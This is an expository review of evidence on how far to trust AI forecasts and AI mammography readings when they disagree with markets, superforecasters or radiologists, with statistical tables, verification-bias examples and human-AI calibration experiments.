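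The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Opinion has shifted even without those results. The superforecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now considers them close in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), where he discloses that he has been working with an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions.

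### Professionals and bots on the same questions

In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus gives AI systems and paid professionals the same current questions, which avoids the problem of an old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The bots finished 0.26 points per question behind on the tournament's head-to-head scale, where zero is a tie (p = 0.935).

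| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots have clearly caught up since 2025, but the summer result is imprecise. A gap of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true lead of six points for either side. The result also depends on which bots are on the team, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Professionals took the four highest individual places.

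### What parity implies about contradictions

If a model and a group of experts have the same average Brier score on the same questions, the differences between their scores add up to zero. So when they disagree, the truth lies on average midway between the two forecasts, with larger disagreements counting more.

In that case, a planner who has to adopt one side's probabilities throughout has no reason to prefer either. She would do better to average them, because for any outcome

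Brier score of the midpoint = average of the two Brier scores − (gap)²/4

If the model assigns a probability of 80% to each of a set of claims, the specialists assign 20%, and half of the claims come true, the model and the specialists each have an average Brier score of 0.34. The midpoint forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which is better because lower Brier scores mean smaller errors.

Matching the experts overall does not show that a model is right when it disagrees with them. The model can also do better than the experts on one topic and worse on another, yet still match them overall.

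ForecastBench's parity finding does not support even the conclusion about the midpoint. The superforecasters and the current AI systems have never answered the same question on ForecastBench, so they have no disagreements to examine. FutureEval has shared questions, but its headline result averages over all of them.

Parity between human and AI forecasters also does not protect against errors they share. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one. He also lists types of question where parity remains untested, such as how one event would change the chance of another. He says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

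### The copier line

The market price is a better comparison for studying contradictions, because it exists for every market question that an AI system answers. In August 2026 Dominus compared it with all 527 ForecastBench entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Many of these entries were versions of the same models with different prompts. Dominus resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in its score. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for 527 tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

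The analysis also calculates what an entrant would score by submitting the market price unchanged. Dominus calls this score the copier line and argues that any evaluation that gives models a strong answer in the prompt should report it. Copying the price in the prompt scores 70.9, and copying the price on the due date, ten days later, would score 72.3.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
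|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The second and third rows come from a controlled comparison. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on identical questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Including the price improved the index in 29 of 30 such comparisons, by a median of almost 16 points. The models barely beat a forecaster who always says 50% when they weren't given the price, and even when they were, they did worse overall than if they had just repeated it.

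The count of 442 slightly overstates the failure, because the scoring rule compares forecasts with a fresher price than the one in the prompt. On questions where both prices are known, the fresher price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so an entrant who copied the prompt's price exactly would trail by 0.0076. Some of the 442 may have done no worse than that. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored at or below the lower copier line.

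Two entries came close to showing a statistically significant lead over the market. Cassi's system was better by 0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median was better by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Neither lead is significant after correcting for the number of entries, since the only significant result among 527 would need a p-value below 0.0001. Dominus argues that both should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the organizers chose as the benchmark before any scores were available. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for doing well on largely the same data.

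Failing the correction doesn't show that Cassi's system is no better than the market. New questions would settle it.

A score close to what a system would get by copying the market price does not prove that it copied. The forecasts of 77 entries correlated above 0.95 with the market price, but an independent forecaster as good as the market would also often give forecasts close to that price. The superforecasters saw the price too, and some cited it in their reasoning.

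### How much information forecasters add to the price

A forecaster can score worse than the market and still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. Vaticinus Research looked for such information in ForecastBench data using the incremental log-likelihood described in the previous section, which measures how much the log score improves when a forecast is added to a formula that already includes the price. The unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat on a claim means the probability assigned to the actual outcome was multiplied by *e*, or about 2.72.

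Across 25 rounds and 370,972 forecasts from July 2024 to May 2026, AI models added about 0.001 nats per forecast. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the single round for which their forecasts are public. If the price implied a 50% probability for the outcome that occurred, a gain of 0.09 nats would raise that probability to 54.7%, and 0.001 nats would raise it to 50.05%.

In July 2024, 17 model families answered questions with and without the market price in their prompts. Every family's Brier score improved when the price was included, but the models added close to nothing to the price either way. The configuration with the best Brier score that month, a version of GPT-4o that had seen the prices, added nothing measurable, so a user with access to the market had no reason to consult the model.

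The human figure is much less certain than the figure for models. It comes from 23 superforecasters who each answered about 28 market questions, drawn from 56 in all. With so few answers per person, the correction for chance patterns is only approximate. Vaticinus also compared the superforecasters with the AI models of the time on the same 56 questions, to rule out that the humans had easier ones. The humans led by 0.087 nats, but the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.177. Some of their contribution may also come from correcting known biases in prices, which anyone could do without special knowledge of the events.

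The near-zero figure for models comes from a main sample made up mostly of general-purpose systems with standard prompts, rather than research agents like Cassi's. Research agents and other outside submissions did better, at 0.0040 nats against 0.0012, but the difference depends heavily on one good round, and some of these systems could search the live web. Vaticinus suggests, only as a hypothesis, that research adds something that larger models do not, and as a developer of forecasting systems it has a commercial interest in that idea.

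Vaticinus found no improvement over the two years. But recent rounds had only 40 to 100 resolved market questions each, compared with about 250 in the early ones, so they provide less evidence about the newest models.

### Models that beat the price

More recent models do better on Prophet Arena, a benchmark from a team centered on the University of Chicago. It takes live questions from prediction markets and gives every model the same news and the current prices. The first results, in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), showed a Brier score of 0.184 for GPT-5 and 0.187 for the market over 1,367 events, 76% of them about sports. The margin of error on each score was 0.006, so the two were effectively tied. In a simulation, betting a dollar on every question according to GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents per dollar.

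Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, studied 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on questions from the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly better than the market price, but only by 0.003 to 0.008 on a Brier-type score. Judging by the reported intervals, a correction for 18 models as strict as the one in the Copier Line analysis would probably leave none of these leads significant. But two versions of the older GPT-5.5 scored worse than the market, so the newer models seem to be improving.

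The study's main subject is why accuracy and profit can come apart, and the answer is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust a contradiction. Let the model say *p*, let the market price be *e*, and let the true chance be *q*. Suppose a gambler buys contracts in proportion to the gap, which means betting against the event when *p* is below *e*. Ignoring trading costs, the expected profit is proportional to

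2(*p* − *e*)(*q* − *e*) = [(*e* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)²] + (*p* − *e*)²

The bracketed term is the model's expected difference score, and the last term is the squared gap. The left side shows that the gambler profits whenever the true chance is on the model's side of the price, even if it doesn't reach the midpoint needed for a positive difference score.

In one of the paper's examples, the model gives a probability of 90%, the market price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%. The model is much less accurate than the market, but betting on its forecast is still profitable on average because a contract that costs 50 cents is worth 60. The model is right that the market price is too low but overestimates by how much, so its forecast is useful for choosing which side to bet on even though its probability shouldn't be accepted as the true chance.

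The same formula can show how far to move from the price toward a model's forecast. Gu and colleagues report the two parts of the profit separately, as percentages of the money staked. Dividing the score lead by twice the squared gap and adding one half gives the truth's average position between the price (0%) and the model's forecast (100%), with larger gaps weighted more heavily. The last column of the table gives this result for their figures. B and C are different prompts.

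| Model | Score lead over the market | Squared gap | Simulated return | Position of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | 16.7 | +29.0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | 15.9 | +26.7% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | 27.2 | +38.9% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | +16.8% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | 22.9 | +7.3% | 16% |

If the market price is 40 cents and a model's forecast is 60%, these averages imply that a user should move to about 57% for Claude Fable 5, but only to about 45% for GPT-5.5 with prompt B. For the top three models, the lower ends of the reported intervals would put the truth roughly 53% to 60% of the way from the price to the forecast, only just past the midpoint. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that when some models disagree with a market, their forecasts deserve more weight than the market price.

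Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Gu and colleagues also let an agent based on Gemini 3 trade with $200 of real money for 26 days, and it ended with $361. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%, so a few trades produced most of the profit.

### Forecasts sorted by distance from the price

An average over all gaps between forecast and price could hide a model that makes good small corrections and bad large ones. Gu and colleagues checked this by sorting forecasts by their distance from the price and counting how often the outcome fell on the model's side. If the model gives 70% and the price is 30 cents, this should happen 70% of the time if the model is right and 30% of the time if the price is right. At 60% and 40 cents, the rates are 60% and 40%. For gaps centered on 50%, like these, the rate should therefore rise with the gap if the model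 is right, fall if the market is right, and stay near 50% if the truth lies midway.

The models fell into three groups:

- Gemini 3 and Claude Opus rarely strayed far from the price, and their win rates stayed roughly flat as the gap grew. About nine-tenths of their forecasts were within 15 points of it.
- Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 strayed further and more often, and their win rates declined gradually.
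- GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 usually stayed close to the price, but their win rates fell steeply on the occasions when they did not.

To imitate the third group, the researchers built an artificial forecaster whose win rate fell by six percentage points for every ten points of gap. With gaps centered on 50%, one would expect a fall of five points if the market were right. For models like these, a large gap is a reason to trust the market more than the model. None of the three groups had a win rate that rose with the gap, as it would for a model that deserved full deference. The analysis stops at gaps of 50 points because larger ones were too rare, so it does not cover the 60-point gap in the planner's case.

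The size of the gap is only part of the story, because it also matters how certain the market is. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, without showing them the price. They then took the 303 forecasts on which Claude Opus 4.5, using web search, differed from the price by more than 20 points:

| Market price | Forecasts | Share the model won | Model's Brier score compared with the market's |
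|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of 50% | 68 | 80.9% | 48% lower |
| 10 to 20 points from 50% | 52 | 65.4% | 17% lower |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 19.8% | 72% higher |

Opus was usually right when it contradicted an uncertain market and usually wrong when it contradicted a nearly certain one. Even when the market was nearly certain, though, Opus's disagreement seems to have been informative. Markets that put an event below 10% or above 90% should be wrong less than 10% of the time, but they were wrong about 20% of the time when Opus contradicted them. In some of these cases Opus had a good reason to doubt the market but gave it too much weight, so a user would have done best to move a little way from the market's forecast towards Opus's.

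These figures have no margins of error, and each market could appear up to five times, so the 81 forecasts may represent only a few dozen events. Lee and colleagues also ran the test retrospectively and relied on a date filter to keep later news out of the web searches, and any news that got through would have made the model's forecasts look better than they were.

Dominus found a similar pattern in ForecastBench's much larger dataset. Relative to the market, the average entry did best on questions priced near 50% and worst on those priced near 0% or 100%. About half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five points of 0% or 100%, so an average over all of them gives little weight to the questions on which models have the best chance of adding information to the market price.

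How well models do against the market also depends on timing and topic. In the study by Lee and colleagues, Opus had a 17% lower Brier score than the market just after trading opened and an 83% higher one just before it closed. Yang and colleagues also found that several models beat the market well before an event but fell behind in the last hours, as traders reacted to breaking news. A new market with few traders is easy to beat, and a model that beats it early may only be using public news that the price does not yet reflect. Across all its forecasts, Opus beat the market on sports and economic data but lost to it on politics, finance, and science and technology.

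The planner's specialists put the drug trial at 20%, between a toss-up and near-certainty. Lee and colleagues give no win rate for large disagreements in that range. Opus had a Brier score 19% higher (worse) than the market's over all its forecasts on markets priced between 10% and 30% or between 70% and 90%.

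## Evidence from cancer screening where AI and radiologists disagreed

In medicine, a disagreement can determine whether anyone learns the answer, though a prediction market settles every question, whichever side was right. In screening mammography, the X-ray examination of women without breast symptoms, AI systems read the same images as qualified radiologists, and later diagnoses can show who was right. But if only the AI flags a woman's mammogram, she usually goes home without further tests.

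Many screening programs use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. If they disagree, or in some programs even if both suspect cancer, a consensus discussion (called arbitration in Britain) decides whether to recall the woman for more imaging and possibly a biopsy. A cancer found after recall is called screen-detected, and one found between a negative screen and the next screen is called an interval cancer.

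A reader flags a case when the chance of cancer is high enough to justify a closer look, which can be well below 50%. In Norway, about 15% of recalled women turned out to have cancer. Most of the studies below record only whether the AI's score passed a threshold, so they can show how often the AI was right when it disagreed with radiologists, but not whether its probabilities were calibrated.

### How often two radiologists disagree

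Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women screened in Norway, with two years of follow-up. In 7.4% of examinations, one radiologist flagged the mammogram and the other cleared it. Radiologists then discussed these examinations to reach a consensus, and cleared three-quarters of them.

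| Decision on a lone flag | Women | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 8,810 | 697 found at assessment (7.9%) |
| Dismissed | 27,008 | 340 diagnosed within two years (1.3%) |

Across all rows, about 2.9% of lone flags were followed by a cancer diagnosis. Although that rate is low, the 697 cancers were 23% of all those the program detected. Even the dismissed flags were somewhat informative. By comparison, only about 0.5% of women whom both radiologists had cleared received a diagnosis over the same period. Some of the later cancers may have been unrelated to the original flag, since a few could have been in the other breast.

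An AI that is right about 3% of the cases that only it flags would therefore be about as accurate as a radiologist who flags a case that a colleague does not.

### Lone flags from an AI

In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a flag from any of the three led to a consensus discussion. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, report what happened to each combination of flags:

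| Who flagged | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per recall | Cancers per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 137 | 34% | 28% |

The AI disagreed with both radiologists in the first and third rows. In the first, only the AI flagged something suspicious, and 22% of the recalled women had cancer, compared with 3.4% after a flag from one radiologist. In the third, both radiologists flagged something and the AI did not, and 351 of the 360 recalled women did not have cancer.

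The consensus discussion recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. If it chose the most suspicious images, this stricter selection would by itself have raised the AI's success rate among recalled women, so that rate doesn't show that the AI's lone flags were six times as reliable. Across all flags, recalled or not, the AI's lead shrinks to 1.0% against 0.5%, and 1,800 of its lone flags have no outcome in these figures. There is no evidence that 22% of all the AI's lone flags were correct, which would imply about 417 cancers when all five groups together produced 235. The AI's lead is also smaller for invasive cancers alone, which Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports in 13% of AI-only recalls and about 3% of one-radiologist recalls.

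A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), found a much higher success rate with a more selective AI. It followed 461,818 women through routine screening, 260,739 of them with AI support. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system. The radiologist read each mammogram first. If the radiologist considered it normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious region.

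Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls. Of those recalls, 204 (38%) found cancer. That is 9.1% of the alerts seen, and it is a minimum because the rejected alerts may have included more cancers. This AI selected only 1.5% of mammograms for alerts, while the AI in ScreenTrustCAD flagged 5.5%, so this AI's flags should be right more often. Each alert also contradicted only one radiologist, and the other may already have been suspicious.

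The German data also cover the opposite disagreement, in which the AI rated a mammogram normal and a radiologist did not. The best evidence comes from the control group, where the software rated the images but the radiologists never saw the ratings. Of the 5,454 women in that group who went to a consensus discussion after such a disagreement, 1,162 were recalled and 25 had cancer, a rate of 4.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.2 per 1,000 among all the women screened. On average, then, the AI's "normal" rating lowered the probability of cancer more than the radiologist's suspicion raised it, though a program that relied on the AI's rating would have missed those 25 cancers.

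### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when the result of a reading affects whether the patient gets the test that would check that result. When only the AI flags a mammogram and the radiologists reject the flag, the patient gets no biopsy, so outcomes are missing mainly for cases where the AI and the radiologists disagreed. Eisemann and colleagues mention this as a weakness of studies that run an AI on old mammograms.

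The missing outcomes can make the same AI look underconfident or overconfident. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 women a 5% chance of cancer, while radiologists put the chance at 1%. After a consensus discussion, the 100 most suspicious cases are recalled, and biopsies find 20 cancers. Another 20 women among the remaining 900 have cancer, but nobody looks for it. Follow-up until the next screening round finds 16 of those 20 cancers.

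| Analyst's method | Cancers counted | Apparent rate | Error in the AI's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only recalled women | 20 of 100 | 20% | 15 points too low |
| Treat everyone else as healthy | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 3 points too high |
| Add cancers found in follow-up | 36 of 1,000 | 3.6% | 1.4 points too high |
| True state at screening | 40 of 1,000 | 4% | 1 point too high |

The method also affects whether the AI or the radiologists score better. On the Brier score, the AI does better if the cancer rate is above 3%, the midpoint between their probabilities. Treating every woman without a biopsy as healthy makes the radiologists score better, although the AI's probability was closer to the true rate. Counting only recalled women correctly favors the AI but greatly overstates its lead.

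### What follow-up repairs

*Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (2023) shows how follow-up changes the count of cancers. Waugh, Evans and colleagues ran an AI on the 2017 mammograms of women attending a Melbourne screening service for the first time. Radiologists had recalled 463 women to whom the AI did not give its top score, and four of these women had cancer. The AI gave its top score to 533 women whom the radiologists had not recalled. On the day of screening, its success rate among these 533 women was necessarily zero, because nobody had examined them further.

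Over the next two years or so, at least eight of the 533 were diagnosed with invasive cancer that had already shown visible signs in 2017, according to three experienced radiologists who reviewed the images. Counting these diagnoses, the AI was right in at least 1.5% of the cases that it alone had flagged, and the radiologists were right in 0.9% of the cases that only they had flagged. The numbers are far too small to show that the AI was better, but the apparent result of four to nil was an artefact.

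A larger British study followed women for 39 months. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second of two human readers with Google's AI, using old mammograms from 45,602 women. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the disagreements afresh. They overruled the AI's recall of 2,307 women who remained free of cancer and 93 who were diagnosed with it. Of the 93 cancers, 13 were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening round.

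Of the overruled recalls, 3.9% were for women who had been diagnosed with cancer by the end of follow-up. Not all the overruled recalls were flagged by the AI alone, since one of the two centers also arbitrated cases that both readers had wanted to recall. The AI was also sometimes right by luck, as it had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 cancers with a known location. Excluding a similar proportion of all 93 cancers would reduce the 3.9% to about 2.2%.

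The human readers could consult a woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. Earlier mammograms were available for about 70 of the 93 cancers, and in two-thirds of those cases the readers said the images had affected their decision. The earlier images may have misled the readers in these cases, perhaps because a slow-growing cancer had changed little since the last visit.

Two AI models can agree and both be wrong. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined mammograms that two models had both placed in their most suspicious 5%, although both radiologists had cleared them and the women stayed free of cancer for up to six years. About 70% of the marked features were calcifications alone, small mineral deposits that are often harmless. Two reviewers, who knew there was no cancer, rated 93% of the cases as normal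 when they had earlier mammograms for comparison but only 58% when they did not.

Supporters of AI sometimes overstate how often later diagnoses confirm its findings. In Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists*, the researcher Suzanne van Winkel says that when the AI detects a tumor the radiologists don't recognize, it "often" appears in a later scan. This appears to have been uncommon in the study itself, *AI as an independent second reader*. One radiologist and the AI together would have recalled women after 2,112 of 42,236 mammograms. Of these recalls, 1,830 were without a screen-detected cancer, and 67 of those (3.7%) preceded a diagnosis during four years of follow-up. The radiologist made some of the 1,830 recalls, but even if the AI made only half of them, including all 67 that preceded a diagnosis, cancer was later diagnosed after only about 7% of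 the AI's share.

Follow-up can also be wrong about whether cancer was present at screening. Some cancers start after the screen, and counting them as successes credits the AI with detecting cancers that weren't there yet. In the Melbourne study, the reviewers found no sign of 15 of the 28 later cancers in the 2017 images. A slow-growing cancer can also go undetected throughout follow-up, even though a biopsy would have found it.

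Testing the women whom the AI flagged avoids much of the wait for cancers to appear. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a randomized trial that invited women with a negative mammogram whose AI score was in the top 6.9%. One group gets an MRI scan, which provides outcomes that would otherwise be missing. The other group gets no scan, and the trial compares how many advanced cancers appear in each group over 27 months.

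Even a well-measured success rate may not last. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system at two London screening services in 2023, with thresholds based on older images. The system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had to raise the thresholds. The system still ranked mammograms about as well as before, but it disagreed with the radiologists about many more women.

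### Studies that start from known outcomes

Researchers can avoid missing outcome data by studying only confirmed cancers, but such a study can't show how often a flagged mammogram turns out to be cancer. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, studied 454 women in South Korea who had developed cancer in the second breast. The AI alone detected 66 of the cancers on mammograms, radiologists alone detected 38, both detected 205 and neither detected 145. Ultrasound and other methods had found the cancers that the radiologists missed.

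This is good evidence that AI and radiologists each miss cancers that the other detects. It cannot show how often the AI is right when it flags a case that radiologists do not, because only cases with cancer were selected, which makes every flag correct.

Jung and colleagues also included 454 similar women without cancer. The AI flagged 28 of them, including 25 whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative. Of the 91 women in the study whom only the AI flagged, 66 (73%) had cancer. But half of the women in the study had cancer, compared with 0.6% in ordinary screening. At that lower rate, if the AI's error rates stayed the same, screening 100,000 women would yield about 87 correct AI-only flags and 5,500 false ones, so 1.6% of those flags would be correct.

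Claims about interval cancers need the same caution. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that 38% of all interval cancers followed examinations that the AI had rated in the most suspicious 10%. But that 10% was about 100,000 examinations, and of those without a screen-detected cancer, only 0.7% were followed by an interval cancer.

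Biopsied lesions come closer to what a conditional calibration check needs, because they include both cancers and false alarms. Han, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, compared an AI's scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, with radiologists' suspicion of 194 lesions at a Korean clinic. Their figures give the share that proved malignant for each combination:

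| Radiologists' suspicion | AI score below 35 | AI score 35 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 60 (17%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Moderate or high | 8 of 41 (20%) | 63 of 77 (82%) |

When the AI and the radiologists disagreed, the AI's score added a lot of information about whether a lesion was malignant. Among the more suspicious lesions, 60% were malignant overall, but only 20% of those with a low AI score were. Among the less suspicious ones, the rate was 22% overall and 44% for those with a high score. The 44% is based on only 16 lesions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The table also has no row for mammograms that radiologists considered normal, because women with normal mammograms do not get biopsies.

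## Experiments with people who receive AI advice

A radiologist who sees an AI alert has already formed an opinion of the mammogram and must decide whether to change it. In the German screening program, radiologists accepted just under half of the alerts they saw. A calibrated probability might help the radiologist decide, since it shows how often the AI is right. But people with AI advice often do no better than the AI alone or the unaided person, whichever performs better. Peng and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others in which most studies found this result.

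### Why a calibrated AI can mislead a sensible user

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) trace part of the problem to calibration itself. They consider a user who forms her own confidence that a claim is true, sees the AI's probability, and then decides "yes" or "no". They call her rational if a rise in either number never turns her "yes" into a "no". For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when her confidence and the AI's probability are both 70% would also treat when both are 80%. They prove that such a user can be unable to make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated and her own confidence is informative.

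Their proof contains a small example, which the table illustrates with 600 claims. Each combination that occurs has 100 claims, and the table shows how many of them are true.

| User's confidence | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | – | – |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | – |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI is calibrated, because 120 of the 300 claims it rates at 40% are true, as are 100 of the 200 at 50% and 80 of the 100 at 80%. The share of true claims also rises with the user's confidence, from 20% to 50% to 60%. But if she answers "yes" to claims the AI rates at 50% when her confidence is medium, where 80 of 100 are true, she must also answer "yes" when her confidence is high, where only 20 of 100 are true. With the best rule she can use, she gets 420 claims right. Someone who knew the table could get 480 right by answering "yes" only in the three combinations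 with 80 true claims.

The AI in this example lacks what Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call human alignment. Let *h* be the user's confidence and *b* the AI's. The AI is perfectly aligned with the user if

P(true | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(true | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′

In the table, this means the numbers must never fall as one moves right, down or both. But they fall from 80 to 20 down the middle column, and they also fall along the bottom row. When the condition holds, some rational rule is also the best possible rule. Small violations reduce accuracy only slightly. For example, if all right answers count equally and the share of true claims never falls by more than two points, some rational rule comes within five points of the best possible accuracy.

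Alignment concerns only the order of the shares, so an AI that halved all its probabilities would remain aligned. Calibrating the AI separately within each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration, is enough to produce alignment. The AI in the example would then give 20% or 80% depending on the combination, and the user could answer "yes" whenever it gave 80%. But the AI would need to receive her confidence before giving a probability, and two doctors might get different probabilities for the same patient. Even an AI that gives the exact frequency of the outcome for its own inputs can be misaligned, because the user's confidence may reflect information missing from those inputs.

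The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that they are common. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for evidence in existing data on 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, people's incomes and photographs of cities. Alignment was best on the city task, the only task where people with advice outperformed the advice itself. This is weak evidence because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways, and the researchers ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

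### The card game

To vary alignment deliberately, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, recruited 703 people for an online card game. Of these, 302 only supplied data for recalibration, and about 100 played in each of four groups. A game had 24 rounds, which went as follows:

1. The player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, stated a confidence that a card drawn from the pile would be red, and guessed its color.
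2. The AI's probability of red appeared, and the player could revise both answers.
3. The player saw the card and won or lost a point. Each point at the end was worth 12 pence.

Three of the four groups had the same AI, which was calibrated by design. At each probability it stated, half of the piles were redder than that and half were less red by the same amount. These three groups differed only in which 21 cards the players saw. In the low-alignment group, the selection favored black cards when the pile was redder than the AI stated, and red cards when it was less red. At any given AI probability, these players were therefore more confident of red when red was less likely. The second group saw a random selection, and the third saw one with the opposite bias. The fourth group saw cards chosen as in the low-alignment group, but its AI's probabilities were recalibrated separately for each of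 four levels of the player's own confidence.

| Group | Largest alignment violation | AI's measured calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Low alignment | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Random selection | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Opposite bias | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Low alignment, recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The main outcome was how often a player's final guess matched the majority color of the pile, which is the best possible guess. After a wrong first guess, this rate was at least 0.15 higher in the random-selection and opposite-bias groups than in the low-alignment group. So the AI helped least in the low-alignment group, even though its measured calibration there was among the best.

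Recalibration raised the rate by only 0.02, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong, with an improvement only about 2.6 times as probable as no improvement.

The 0.02 difference is the better guide to what a designer could achieve, because that comparison kept the players' evidence the same and changed only the AI's numbers. The 0.15 difference came from changing the cards, which also changed when the advice could help. In the opposite-bias group, the selection misled players mainly when the AI favored the right color and overstated its share. In the low-alignment group, it misled them mainly when the AI understated the right color or favored the wrong one. Part of the 0.15 therefore probably came from better advice when players needed it, rather than better use of the advice.

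The theorem's mechanism seems to have mattered little. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the accuracy of the best rational rule in each group and found almost no difference between groups, although the accuracy of the players' final guesses differed more.

Playing a card game is also very different from making a specialist's judgement. The players were lay people with no stake in their first opinion, and they learned the result of every round immediately. The recalibration used more than 6,000 rounds played by people in the same situation. Specialists who judge late-stage drug trials will never produce a record of that size, and the same level of confidence may correspond to different accuracy from one year to the next.

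### How people use an AI's confidence

The theory assumes that people trust an AI more when it is more confident. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can unlearn this tendency. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants saw a cloud of moving dots, then an AI's answer about which color had the most dots and how confident the AI was. They then judged whether the AI was right. The colors actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could learn only from the AI's confidence and the feedback.

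| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned within minutes to correct for an AI that was too confident or not confident enough. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people who faced it were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Something like a reversal can happen when a model's forecast differs from a good benchmark. In the forecasting data, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 were right less often the further their forecasts were from the market price. Many users would probably be slow to notice this, particularly where outcomes take years.

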